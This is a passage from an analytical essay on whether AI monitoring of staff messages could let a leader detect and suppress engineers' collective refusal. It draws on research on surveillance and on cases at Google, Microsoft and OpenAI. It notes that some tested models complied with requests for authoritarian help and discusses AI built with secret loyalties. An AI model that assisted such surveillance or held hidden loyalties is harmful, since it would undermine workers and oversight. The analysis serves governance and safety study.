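He gave the example of two colleagues standing at opposite ends of a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement invites them both for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. Both hear the invitation, but neither can see whether the other heard it, so both may stay on the bus unless they make eye contact.

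If an engineer emails a complaint to ten colleagues by blind copy, each learns what it says. If the engineer lists the recipients openly, each also learns who else received it, and that the others know this too. An open list is more useful for organising but more dangerous to the organiser.

Governments have tried to avoid creating common knowledge. In 1977 Egypt's president, Anwar el-Sadat, tried to raise the price of bread, and riots followed. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice the change in their own loaves but couldn't be sure how many others had.

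Common knowledge can also start a refusal that would never begin one person at a time. Suppose all 100 engineers have a threshold of 20, so each will refuse only if at least 20 others do. Nobody will go first. But if a meeting makes it clear to everybody that they all have this threshold, they can stop work together, each with 99 others. A petition can achieve the same thing if its organiser keeps the names secret until 21 people have signed.

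Chwe argued that close-knit groups, in which a person's friends also know each other, spread news slowly but are good at creating common knowledge. A team that eats lunch together every day may therefore find it easier to refuse than a larger group of engineers who each know only one or two of the others.

### Three ways monitoring could work, and one way it could backfire

These theories suggest that monitoring could prevent a refusal by frightening people, by identifying first movers so that a manager can remove them, or by helping the manager stop people from learning about each other. Monitoring could also anger people. The table applies these effects to the second group of engineers, which has ten first movers and 90 others.

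| What happens | How many refuse |
|---|---|
| Fear raises the thresholds of the other 90 by five | 100 |
| Fear raises their thresholds by six | 10 |
| The manager removes three first movers, and fear raises the other thresholds by three | 7 |
| The manager dismisses ten engineers at random | About 49 on average |
| Engineers can see refusals only in their own team of 25, and each team has two or three first movers | 10 |
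| The manager removes six first movers, and anger lowers the other thresholds by one | 94 |

Fear makes people more reluctant to join, which raises their thresholds. This adds to the effect of removing first movers. The refusal spreads to everyone left only if the number of first movers removed plus the rise in the other thresholds is five or less. The table's figures apply only if the first movers are fearless, because if fear raised their thresholds by even one, nobody would start.

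With good information, a manager can achieve much more through six well-chosen transfers than through ten random dismissals. The random dismissals remove only one first mover on average. They also leave gaps higher up, and the refusal stops at the sixth gap.

The manager can block shared knowledge without knowing who is disloyal, by splitting up a team, closing a discussion forum or delaying a message to a large mailing list. In the example with separate teams, every first mover still refuses, but the other engineers each need to see at least five refusals before refusing, and none of them sees more than three.

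The last row shows how monitoring could backfire. Removing six first movers would normally leave only four people refusing. But if the removals made each remaining person willing to join with one fewer colleague already refusing, the refusal would spread to all of them.

A manager therefore faces a tradeoff in deciding whether to keep monitoring secret. Monitoring frightens people only if they know or suspect that it exists. But announcing it to the whole staff gives them a shared complaint, and each of them learns that everyone else has heard about it. Secret monitoring avoids this and still lets the manager find first movers, at least until somebody discovers it.

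### The Stasi and trust

East Germany's Stasi provides a long-running test of surveillance by informers, but its effects are hard to measure because it may have recruited more informers in places that were already different. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) deals with this by comparing counties on either side of district borders. The Stasi's district offices had a lot of say in how intensively they spied, while the central government set national laws and policies. Neighbouring counties in different districts could therefore have very different numbers of informers but otherwise similar government.

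The economists also predicted each county's density of informers from the density in the rest of its district. This separated the effect of the district's general strategy from the effect of anything unusual about that county.

They found that an increase in spying of one standard deviation, or over a third of the average, reduced trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations. People in the more heavily watched counties were also less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote. The same increase in spying reduced income by 84 euros a month and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points.

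Lower trust should make refusal harder, because the first person to suggest it has to trust whoever they tell. But Lichter and colleagues measured these effects after Germany's reunification in 1990, when the Stasi no longer existed. Their results show that surveillance can do lasting damage, and provide little evidence of how many protests it prevented at the time.

The historical record is mixed on whether surveillance prevents collective dissent. East Germany's Stasi, founded in February 1950, did not prevent a wave of strikes and demonstrations in June 1953, which took the regime by surprise. The 1960s and 1970s were relatively calm, but the Berlin Wall and the threat of force were also in place, so the calm can't be credited to informers alone. Dissent grew again in the 1980s, and surveillance failed to stop the protests of 1989, the year the Wall fell.

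### Digital surveillance in China

China's Golden Shield project gave police population databases, systems for tracking identity documents, internet surveillance tools and, later, street cameras. Different places received these systems at different times, so Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, could compare changes in counties that had them with changes over the same period in counties that did not.

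After the first phase, counties with completed systems spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on public security, depending on the statistical method. After the second phase, which added cameras, the number of political prisoners rose by about 0.1 per county per year. The average was 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

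By 2017 the difference in prisoner numbers had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from surveillance, but we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

Welfare spending also grew more slowly in the counties with the new systems. Xu's theory is that a dictator who can't identify determined opponents has to keep everyone else content with public services so that moderates won't join a protest. Once surveillance identifies the opponents, the dictator can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Something similar could happen in a company. A manager who doesn't know which engineers might lead a refusal has a reason to change the project or improve conditions for everybody. The manager has less reason to do so when software lists the likely leaders.

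Xu counted arrests and spending, so his results show how the state used surveillance but don't directly show that it reduced protest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) come closer in *AI-tocracy*, which combines records of unrest across China with government contracts for facial-recognition software. They found that local governments bought more of the software after unrest. Simply comparing protest levels in places with more and less of it would therefore be misleading, because places with a lot of it might have more protests only because protests had led them to buy it.

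To get around this, the economists looked at conditions that encourage protest, such as good weather. Stanford SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a summary of the research, reports that these conditions led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the software. A year after buying it, police departments had fewer officers and assigned more of their new recruits to desks instead of street patrols.

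This is fairly direct evidence that AI can suppress collective action when the monitoring is already in place, but it applies less well to an office. Facial recognition helps police identify people in a street, and those people risk prison. An employer who reads messages may learn about a plan earlier, but can usually do no worse than dismiss the planners.

### When surveillance provokes resistance

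In survey experiments in China, Xu (2022) found that both digital and in-person surveillance deterred political participation. He concluded that digital surveillance could expand quickly without much public resistance because it is less intrusive than in-person surveillance. If that also holds at work, employees could be less angry about an AI system that reads their messages than about a manager who asks them to inform on each other.

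The public's tolerance of surveillance may depend on what people believe it is for. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, surveyed more than 2,000 people in China about four increasingly intrusive measures, beginning with cameras in public places. They told some participants about the state's aim of controlling people, and argue that this awareness and the intrusiveness of a measure together shape how people respond. An employer that describes its monitoring software as protection against spies could lose its staff's tolerance if they learned that the software also searched for petitions.

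Fear can also wear off. Chen and Zhan's *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance* found that surveillance made people in China more likely to follow everyday rules, but that the effect weakened as they got used to being watched and reconsidered the risk of breaking the rules. A ruler who relied on fear might therefore have to punish somebody from time to time.

Punishing likely first movers can silence them but make other people readier to join. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) describes research on online activists whom Saudi Arabia had imprisoned. The activists criticised the government less after their release. But internet searches for their names rose when the arrests became known, and their followers became more hostile to the government and more active against it.

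Timing may help explain why repression only sometimes works. In research cited by Xu, Sullivan studied police repression in Guatemala and found that the government could destroy opposition organisations by repeatedly targeting their secret preparations, but that dissent escalated when it attacked protests already under way. This supports the fear that early detection would be especially effective, because it would let a ruler act before others had a public protest to rally around.

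Chinese censors seem to do something similar. According to research that Karpa and colleagues review, they leave much criticism of the government online but remove posts that could lead to collective action. An employer could do the same by letting engineers complain and blocking only messages that propose a meeting or a joint letter. Staff would feel free to speak, and the employer would still learn what they thought.

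People who sign a petition can be punished for it later. In 2004 Venezuela's government obtained a list of several million voters who had signed petitions to remove President Hugo Chávez from office, and used a program called Maisanta to distribute it to officials. Research that Xu cites found that the earnings of voters identified as opponents fell by 5 percent, and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The list gave signers a reason to hesitate before signing another petition.

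### Google from 2018 to 2024

The best-known cases from technology companies are a biased sample. If a manager used monitoring to end a petition after three signatures, the public would probably never hear about it. The cases below can show that monitoring sometimes fails, but not how often it succeeds.

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage. The letter later passed 4,000 signatures, and about a dozen employees resigned. On June 1 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. The Pentagon continued the program with other contractors.

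Bloomberg reported that a much smaller group of nine had also refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win sensitive government contracts. The company postponed the feature. Their action depended more on their skills and position than on their numbers.

Much of the debate about Maven took place on Google's own systems, which the company had the technical means to monitor. No public account shows that Google used monitoring to break up the campaign before the letter came out, and any monitoring it did failed to stop the letter.

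In October 2019 some Google employees accused the company of building a browser extension to detect organising. The extension responded when someone created a calendar event with more than 100 guests or more than ten rooms. Google called the accusation false and said the extension was only a pop-up reminder to reduce unwanted invitations. The public evidence doesn't settle what managers intended.

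Whatever its purpose, a tool of this kind could work without reading anyone's opinions, because large meetings create common knowledge and can be detected from the size of the guest list alone. The extension came too late to affect the Maven letter or a walkout by about 20,000 Google staff in November 2018, and it did not prevent employees from announcing the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021.

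Google responded much more harshly in April 2024, when employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 50 in total. Organisers said some of those dismissed had not taken part, while Google said it had confirmed that all of them had been involved in disruptive activity.

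The sit-ins were public, so Google did not need to predict who would join. No public evidence shows that monitoring detected them beforehand. Google dismissed employees afterwards, and the contract continued. Google's parent company had about 180,000 employees at the time, and few joined the protest. The dismissals may have frightened others, but many employees may also have supported the contract or not cared enough to risk their jobs.

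### Whole Foods and Microsoft

Whole Foods, the supermarket chain owned by Amazon, tried to predict collective action without identifying individuals. In April 2020 Business Insider reported that the company was using a map to rank its 510 stores by risk of unionising. The scores used more than two dozen measures, including the store's racial diversity, employee sentiment, local poverty and distance from a union office. The company said the map helped it direct resources to the stores that needed them most.

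This approach is like estimating how many engineers on a team would refuse without trying to identify them. A manager could respond to a high score from the software by improving conditions, for example by raising pay or replacing a bad supervisor, or by pressuring staff, for example by sending in people to argue against a union.

In January 2025 employees at a Whole Foods store in Philadelphia voted 130 to 100 to unionise, the first such vote to succeed since Amazon bought the chain in 2017. Monitoring had begun years earlier and did not stop them. Other stores did not vote to unionise, but there is no comparison with similar unmonitored stores, so the monitoring may have had a large effect or none.

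Microsoft's case involved shared knowledge more directly. In May 2025, during protests over its work for Israel, employees found that emails containing words such as "Palestine", "Gaza" or "genocide" were not reaching their recipients normally. The Verge reported that emails with the deliberate misspelling "P4lestine" got through. Microsoft said that people had sent political emails to tens of thousands of colleagues, and that it had taken measures to reduce such emails to staff who had not opted in.

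An employer has an ordinary interest in limiting mass emails unrelated to work. But a filter based on these words also makes it harder for objectors to find each other. It can block a question to one colleague as well as a message to 10,000, and the sender may not know who received it.

The protests had begun before the filter was introduced, and they continued afterwards. Employees and supporters occupied an executive's office in August, and Microsoft dismissed several of those involved. In September it cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The employees had been demanding a wider break with the Israeli military for months, but the Guardian's investigation makes it hard to say how much their protests contributed to the decision.

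### How employees behave under monitoring

Researchers have mainly studied whether monitoring makes employees work harder. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 94 groups of workers. It found essentially no relationship between monitoring and performance (a correlation of −0.01) and slightly more stress among monitored workers (0.11). These averages cover many kinds of monitoring, so a particular system could have better or worse effects.

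Watching people can also lead them to hide things. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Bernstein described a Chinese mobile-phone factory where workers hid faster ways of doing their jobs from managers. When he had curtains put around some production lines, output on those lines rose by 10 to 15 percent. Engineers who hide useful shortcuts could also hide plans for a joint letter, though the factory workers were not organising a refusal.

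Some people behave worse when they know somebody is watching. For *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Thiel and colleagues gave about 200 American employees a set of tasks and told half that they were under electronic surveillance. The monitored half cheated more. The researchers suggested that monitoring made people feel less responsible for their conduct. They found this effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly.

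Cheating on a task is an individual act, and none of these studies measured whether monitored employees were less likely to sign a petition or stop work. The studies support the idea that monitoring can cause resentment and concealment, but they don't show whether that resentment outweighs the fear of joining a protest.

### Joint action at AI companies

Employees at one AI company have already shown how quickly a collective threat to leave can form. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, with a mostly new board.

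The case fits the threshold model well. Microsoft's offer of jobs made leaving less risky, senior staff signed early, and each new signature made the next one safer. No public account suggests that monitoring came before the letter or could have stopped it, since almost everyone had signed within about a day. But the employees were defending their chief executive, and many had a financial interest in the company's stability. Employees would find it much harder to organise a refusal against a popular leader, or one that put their own shares at risk.

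In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to hold to the same limits. The signers argued that the government's pressure depended on employees not knowing where people at the other company stood, a claim close to Chwe's argument about common knowledge.

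Organisers put the letter on an outside website and let people sign anonymously after confirming where they worked. Readers could see how many colleagues had signed without learning all their names. This lowers the risk for the first people to sign and keeps much of the effect of a public count, if people trust the organisers to check the signatures and protect the list.

Both companies could already monitor work accounts, but this did not stop the letter, and there is no public evidence that they used monitoring against the signers. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same week and said it had kept the two limits. In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the government.

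The people who signed the letter and the brief kept working. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and David Robinson from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, but they left separately, so each company had only one person to replace.

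## The argument that cheap monitoring would prevent refusal

The argument that cheap monitoring would end engineers' power over the leader of their project has seven premises:

1. The project needs its engineers.
2. The leader can replace one engineer who refuses, so only a collective refusal can force a change of course.
3. Before they can refuse together, engineers have to talk to each other, and their talk leaves traces that the leader can collect.
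4. Software can recognise this talk in time.
5. The leader can afford the monitoring.
6. The leader can act on the warning without provoking the refusal.
7. The people or machines that run the monitoring will do what the leader wants.

If all seven are true, the leader can break up a collective refusal before it forms, and the engineers are no longer a check on the leader's power.

If the project doesn't need its engineers, they are no better off, because the leader has no reason to fear their refusal, but they keep some of their power if any of the other six premises is false. Monitoring could also work only some of the time. A leader who broke up four out of five refusals would still face the fifth, but few engineers would want to start one at those odds.

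### Versions of the argument

The parts of this argument come from several authors, most of whom write about whole populations and not about engineers.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. It describes three ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, developers could build AI systems with secret loyalties, or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at hacking, planning or designing weapons. The paper is mainly about leaders who no longer need many people, whereas the seven premises describe a leader who still needs them.

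*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, argues that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can question or refuse orders. AI could do much of their work, and it might also let a state "predict and shut down civil unrest before it can exert meaningful pressure".

The premises about talk and detection appear most clearly in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei imagines a powerful AI that reads billions of conversations and could "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow". Reading one company's messages is a far smaller job, and current models can already do it, but a company has fewer ways than a state to suppress any disloyalty it finds.

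Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) argues that surveillance of citizens who might protest rarely has to lead to an arrest, because knowing about it "stops most action before it begins". This version of the argument is simpler because it requires only that people believe someone is watching, not that the software is accurate or the response well judged. It is also easier to undermine, since fear can fade if nothing happens to those who speak up.

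Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) with foreign spies in mind. He proposed that people working on the most advanced AI should accept "constant monitoring and substantially reduced freedoms to leave" and do all their research in rooms built for classified work. A project run this way would give its leader most of what the argument requires, even if nobody intended the monitoring to detect dissent.

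Where doubts are common, software could probably find many of the staff who have them, although nobody has measured how well such software predicts refusal. Using it to read every message costs little compared with engineers' salaries. Investigations, lost work and departures would cost more, but a leader who feared losing the project could probably accept them.

### How many engineers a project can lose

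Leading AI researchers are scarce, and secrecy further limits whom a project can hire. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier research talent is originally from China. A secret state project might therefore be unable to complete background checks on many of the people it wanted, which would make the staff it did clear harder to replace.

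Secrecy also limits how many people understand the work. Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people at a company need to know the key details of a given breakthrough, and he recommends keeping those details from everyone else. This limits what a spy can steal, but it also means few colleagues can take over from someone who refuses.

A few refusals may therefore be enough to block an order. Suppose five engineers know how to restart a system, and each has a 30 percent chance of refusing a particular order, whatever the others do. If any one of them can restart the system alone, the leader fails only if all five refuse, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. If the job takes all five, the leader fails if even one refuses, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. The nine Google engineers who refused to build a security feature had this kind of power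 to block work by refusing.

The leader can respond by training substitutes and having people write down what they know. That makes each engineer replaceable but lets more people into the secret. A leader can also keep an eye on five people without AI, by paying them well and talking to them often. The premise that only a collective refusal matters is therefore true of projects that have paid for substitutes, but doubtful for those where very few people have the necessary knowledge.

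### Slow work and separate resignations

Engineers can also hold back work without coordinating with each other. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), a study of a Malaysian village, the political scientist James C. Scott described how poor farmers resisted landowners by dragging their feet, pretending not to understand and only appearing to comply, all of which need little or no joint planning. An engineer can likewise take three weeks over a two-week task or keep a good idea to themselves, and software would have no planning stage to detect.

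If 300 of 1,000 engineers quietly work at 70 percent of their normal pace, the project loses 9 percent of its labour. A leader could accept that loss. Aschenbrenner considers a 10 percent slowdown acceptable if it keeps secrets from a rival. The loss would be larger if the 300 included the people with the best ideas, since nobody can tell whether someone is withholding an idea or never had one.

Monitoring output might catch some of this, but deliberately slow research looks much like difficult research. Comparing team members with each other won't help either if the whole team slows down.

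Working slowly is better at delaying a project than at stopping a particular act. If the leader orders engineers to switch on a system tomorrow, someone has to refuse that day to stop it.

Resignation needs no coordination either. If 3 percent of the remaining original engineers left each month, each for their own reasons, 31 percent would be gone after a year. Monitoring might identify some of them beforehand, but the leader would still have to persuade them to stay. But gradual departures would give the leader time to hire replacements, which a sudden walkout would not. Restrictions on leaving, like those Aschenbrenner proposes, would remove this option almost entirely.

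### Talk that leaves no record

Workplace software won't record two engineers who discuss a refusal on a walk with their phones at home, so a careful group could do all its early planning in person.

Amodei answers that a powerful AI could also understand in-person conversations "if recording devices can be built or commandeered". Recording is easiest inside a secure building, where the employer decides which devices may enter, and much harder in 5,000 engineers' homes, at least for an employer that has to obey the law.

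An older risk of planning in person is that somebody may tell. Suppose an organiser recruits a colleague, each recruit may recruit others, and every recruiting conversation carries a 1 percent chance that the person approached will expose it to the leader.

| People in the plan | Recruiting conversations | Chance that nobody has told |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 83% |
| 70 | 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 37% |
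| 1,000 | 999 | 0.004% |

A group of 20 has a good chance of staying secret, but a group of 1,000 has almost none, so large refusals were hard to hide long before AI. Monitoring software would help the leader most at the start, because it could flag the first message between two people. Without it, the leader in this example has only an even chance of hearing anything by the time 70 people have joined, which is too late if they include people the project can't replace.

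Engineers who avoid writing anything down coordinate more slowly. They also can't easily show each other how many people have joined, which is what persuades more cautious colleagues.

After a shock, staff can act together without long planning. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, everyone learned of it at once, and within about three days nearly all the staff had signed a letter demanding his return. Even software that found the letter immediately could have left the board very little time to react. A leader can reduce this danger by introducing unpopular changes gradually and telling different teams at different times.

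Amodei also suggests that AI might list people who disagree with a government even if their disagreement isn't explicit in anything they say or do. If so, avoiding the subject would not protect them. But a guess about someone's opinion is poor evidence of what they will do, and a leader who acted on such guesses would lose many engineers who would have kept working.

The premise that talk leaves traces therefore holds mostly for large groups and for people who work in a building the leader controls. It is weakest for small groups whose members know each other well outside work.

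### Putting loyalty before competence

A leader who removes doubters risks angering those who remain, as the evidence on protest shows. The leader may also lose the project's best people.

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this problem for rulers and their ministers in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a minister may get the chance to side with someone plotting against the ruler. A competent minister can judge whether the plotter is likely to win, and so knows when betrayal would benefit them. A less able minister is a safer choice because they can't tell a strong plotter from a weak one. Rulers therefore give up some competence to get loyalty, and the most vulnerable rulers have the strongest reason to do so.

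Unlike ministers, engineers rarely have a rival ruler to join, but their competence can make them dangerous to a leader in a similar way. Engineers who understand a system well are better placed to see how a leader could misuse it and how much the project depends on them.

Suppose the ten best of a project's 100 researchers produce half its useful results. Half of those ten have serious doubts about the leader, compared with a fifth of the other 90. If the leader removed everyone with serious doubts, the project would lose 5 of its best researchers and 18 others, who make up 23 percent of the staff but produce 35 percent of the results. If doubts were equally common in both groups, the project would lose the same share of its results as of its staff.

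Nobody knows whether the best AI researchers are more likely than others to have doubts, but they have more job offers, so they risk less by voicing any doubts they have.

Aschenbrenner argues that strict security is worthwhile even if it slows research. Each company has a reason to avoid the delay because its competitors might overtake it, but the country is better off with 90 percent of the speed and its secrets intact than with full speed and everything stolen. This reasoning is about theft, and a researcher who doubts the leader but guards every secret gives nothing to a foreign rival. Dismissing that person deprives the country of talent without protecting any secrets, and may even help a competitor if the researcher is free to join one.

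A leader can avoid much of the loss through milder measures that keep a doubter's skills on the project, such as moving them to other work or offering a bonus or a promotion. Moving them works less well when the work they object to is also the work they do best.

The leader could also give way. If monitoring shows that 200 engineers would refuse to build a feature, dropping it may be easier than dealing with them. The engineers would then get what they wanted without having to refuse, and monitoring would not have removed their power. This can only happen while the leader needs them and cannot find a way to divide them that is easier than dropping the feature.

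### Who watches the watchers

Monitoring also makes the leader dependent on the people who run it. They know where the leader is weakest, and they can warn a friend, leak what they read or leave a name off a list.

Rulers have long dealt with this danger by dividing their security services. *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), the political scientist Sheena Greitens's study of Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines, describes the dilemma they face. A single, well-informed service handles popular unrest well but could overthrow the ruler. Several rival services are less likely to unite in a coup, but they compete and share less information. Rulers who fear a coup above all tend to choose rival services, and often recruit from a narrow group they trust. Greitens finds that such services understand the population poorly and use more violence.

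A project leader would face a small version of this dilemma. A single monitoring office would see everything the engineers wrote and could decide what to tell the leader. Two offices could check each other, but each might hide things to make the other look bad.

AI could ease the problem. A program that reads messages has no troops or ambitions, and it replaces hundreds of readers who might sympathise with what they read. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) lists the ability to make decisions without human intervention as one feature that makes AI politically different from earlier technology. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that AI systems, if successfully controlled, don't form independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. A leader could also give the same messages to two models from different suppliers and compare the results. Copying the messages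 costs very little, so neither model would lack information the way rival services do.

But somebody has to install the models, write their instructions, update them and keep the machines running. An administrator who can change the instructions can make the software ignore a friend or flag a rival. The leader has replaced several hundred readers with perhaps a dozen maintainers, who are easier to reward and supervise but each have far more control over what the leader sees. At an AI company, the people best able to do this work are also colleagues of the people the software monitors. If they joined the refusal, the software would fail to warn the leader about it.

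A leader might give the maintenance to AI as well. But a reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it. The leader then depends on whoever trained the AI, or on the AI itself if its training went wrong.

The values of the AI's maker might also hinder the leader. In March 2026, Hall tested five leading models for *The Dictatorship Eval*. Some resisted direct requests for authoritarian help, but others often complied. A leader who can choose between models, or retrain a freely available one, would not need to rely on one that refused.

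Human operators may be no better as a safeguard. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China, including face recognition, licence plate tracking and military targeting. Weak compliance by users was one of the features that made abuse easier, because it left human oversight without effect. They also found that dividing a system between many organisations spread out responsibility, so no one was clearly accountable. Division may therefore give a ruler worse information, as Greitens found, while making the system harder for outsiders to control.

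Most governments also depend on foreign suppliers. According to The Insider, an investigative news outlet, China is the only nondemocratic state with the resources to build an AI surveillance system on its own. Others need imported chips, which suppliers can cut off. That threat is weaker for the narrow task of reading one project's messages, because a government can use an open model, which the developer can't take back once it has been downloaded. Global Voices reports that open Chinese models have made surveillance much cheaper for African governments.

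On balance, AI makes the monitoring more likely to work as the leader wants on an ordinary day, because far fewer people have to cooperate. But it also makes the leader more vulnerable to betrayal by any one of those people.

### AI that does the engineers' work

Davidson and colleagues are most concerned about a future in which AI could do everything the engineers do, so a leader would have no need to watch them. Amodei makes the same point about autocracies, which now depend on people, and there are limits to how inhumane those people are willing to be. On this view, the argument about monitoring matters only during a transition, while AI does some of the work and people do the rest.

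The engineers' power to stop a project by refusing to work might not decline steadily during the transition. Suppose a project has 1,000 engineers and needs 800 of them for the work that AI can't do. A refusal stops the project only if more than 200 engineers join it.

| Stage | Engineers employed | Engineers' work done by AI | Engineers still needed | Refusals that stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
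| No automation | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | More than 200 |
| Half automated, everybody kept on | 1,000 | 400 | 400 | More than 600 |
| Half automated, half the staff dismissed | 500 | 400 | 400 | More than 100 |
| Fully automated | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | No number is enough |

At first, automation triples the number of staff needed for a successful refusal, which makes the refusal harder to keep secret. But if the leader then dismisses half the staff to save money, that number falls to half what it was before automation. A leader worried about refusal would therefore keep paying engineers the project no longer needed.

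The table treats one engineer's work as interchangeable with another's. In practice, AI would probably take over some tasks long before others. If the last human tasks were deciding what to train next and approving the results, a handful of people could stop everything. The leader could watch a group that small without AI, but each member would be very hard to replace.

The transition is also when a refusal would matter most. Before AI that obeys only the leader can replace engineers, somebody has to train it, or at least fail to notice that others are doing so. Engineers could then refuse to build it or warn people outside the project. Once the AI can maintain itself, the leader may no longer need any work that later engineers could refuse to do. A leader who planned to do without engineers would therefore need to monitor them for only a few years, and would have a strong reason to spend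 heavily on it.

Nobody knows how long this stage will last. If AI never becomes reliable enough to work without skilled people, the leader will always depend on them and so will always have a reason to monitor them.

### The claim that AI makes authoritarian states less secure

By contrast, Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI will make authoritarian states "*more* not less insecure" in the long run. He gives four main reasons.

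- AI moves easily across borders, so even a strong security service can't keep out hostile systems.
- The state can't punish an AI agent. It governs people by threatening prison or worse, and software has nothing to fear.
- An AI agent can't be loyal either. It can only imitate the devotion to a party or nation on which such states rely.
- AI that replaces workers creates redundant and discontented citizens, while a state that bases its legitimacy on growth remains exposed to economic crises.

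The second and third reasons concern whether the monitoring will do what the ruler wants, but both are overstated. A ruler can't imprison a program but can switch it off, retrain it or restore an earlier copy, none of which is possible with a disloyal officer. The software also doesn't need to feel loyal, only to behave as expected. Veitch is right that rulers would be taking a risk, because the software might not behave as expected in a crisis unlike anything in its training. An officer's fear of prison gives the ruler some guide to what he will do in a crisis, and there is no comparable guide for software.

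Veitch writes about autonomous agents that copy themselves and move between computers. Software that reads messages and produces a list of names needs very little of that autonomy. His argument is therefore a better objection to replacing the engineers with AI agents than to monitoring them with a language model.

It is also a prediction based on legal philosophy rather than measurements. The little evidence on AI and unrest, from Chinese cities that bought facial-recognition software, suggests that AI has so far helped the authorities. Both claims could be true at different times. AI could protect rulers while they use it only to watch people, but endanger those rulers once they rely on it to act.

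### The weakest premise in a democracy

In a democracy with independent courts and competing employers, the leader will have the most trouble acting on a warning of refusal without provoking the refusal itself. An American company can lawfully read its staff's work messages and could probably detect many plans to refuse that they discuss there. But engineers it dismisses can explain why to the press and soon start work for a competitor. Their colleagues can see that refusing did them little harm, and may become more willing to refuse themselves.

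Competing employers probably protect these engineers more than the courts do. Labour law may not protect people who object to what their company makes, and judges might refuse to review a decision to revoke a clearance. The engineers' position would be much weaker if the government merged the leading projects into one, or if secrecy rules stopped people from moving between companies. It would also be weaker in a recession, when fewer competitors are hiring.

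The premise that conversations leave traces is doubtful in a democracy too, since an employer can't follow staff home. But Amodei thinks the US Constitution would probably not stop the government from recording conversations in public places on a massive scale, and that AI could now infer many citizens' loyalties from those recordings. He favours new laws against such uses and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

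AI could help the people who enforce those laws. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) points out that AI "can scale oversight and monitoring just as it can scale surveillance". A court or inspector could have a model check every search that a monitoring office ran and flag any that were about petitions instead of spies. This works only if someone outside the office has a right to see the records, which private employers don't normally grant.

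### The weakest premise in a closed state project

In a closed state project, engineers work in a secure building, need permission to leave and have no other employer to go to. Most of their conversations happen where the leader could record them. If two of them disappear from a team, their colleagues may never learn why. The leader could usually act on a warning without much trouble, though losing talent would hurt more because so few people could pass the vetting.

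The argument's weakest premise is that the people doing the monitoring will comply. Because the project is secret, no court or newspaper checks what the monitoring office tells the leader, who may have no other way of finding out what engineers think. This makes it easier for a few maintainers to deceive the leader.

Even so, this premise has some strength. Tens of thousands of Stasi officers did their jobs for decades, and a dozen well-paid maintainers might do the same. The engineers could not count on one of them changing sides, and would have little chance of knowing beforehand whether anyone had.

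A government could give engineers a lawful way to object. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a design for a US government project to build very powerful AI, includes formal channels for dissent, protection for whistleblowers and pauses that technical staff can trigger. Engineers with those rights would have less need to organise in secret, so monitoring their messages would give the leader less of an advantage. The rights would have to come from a body the leader couldn't overrule, such as a legislature that controlled the project's money. Otherwise the leader could withdraw them before staff had triggered a pause.
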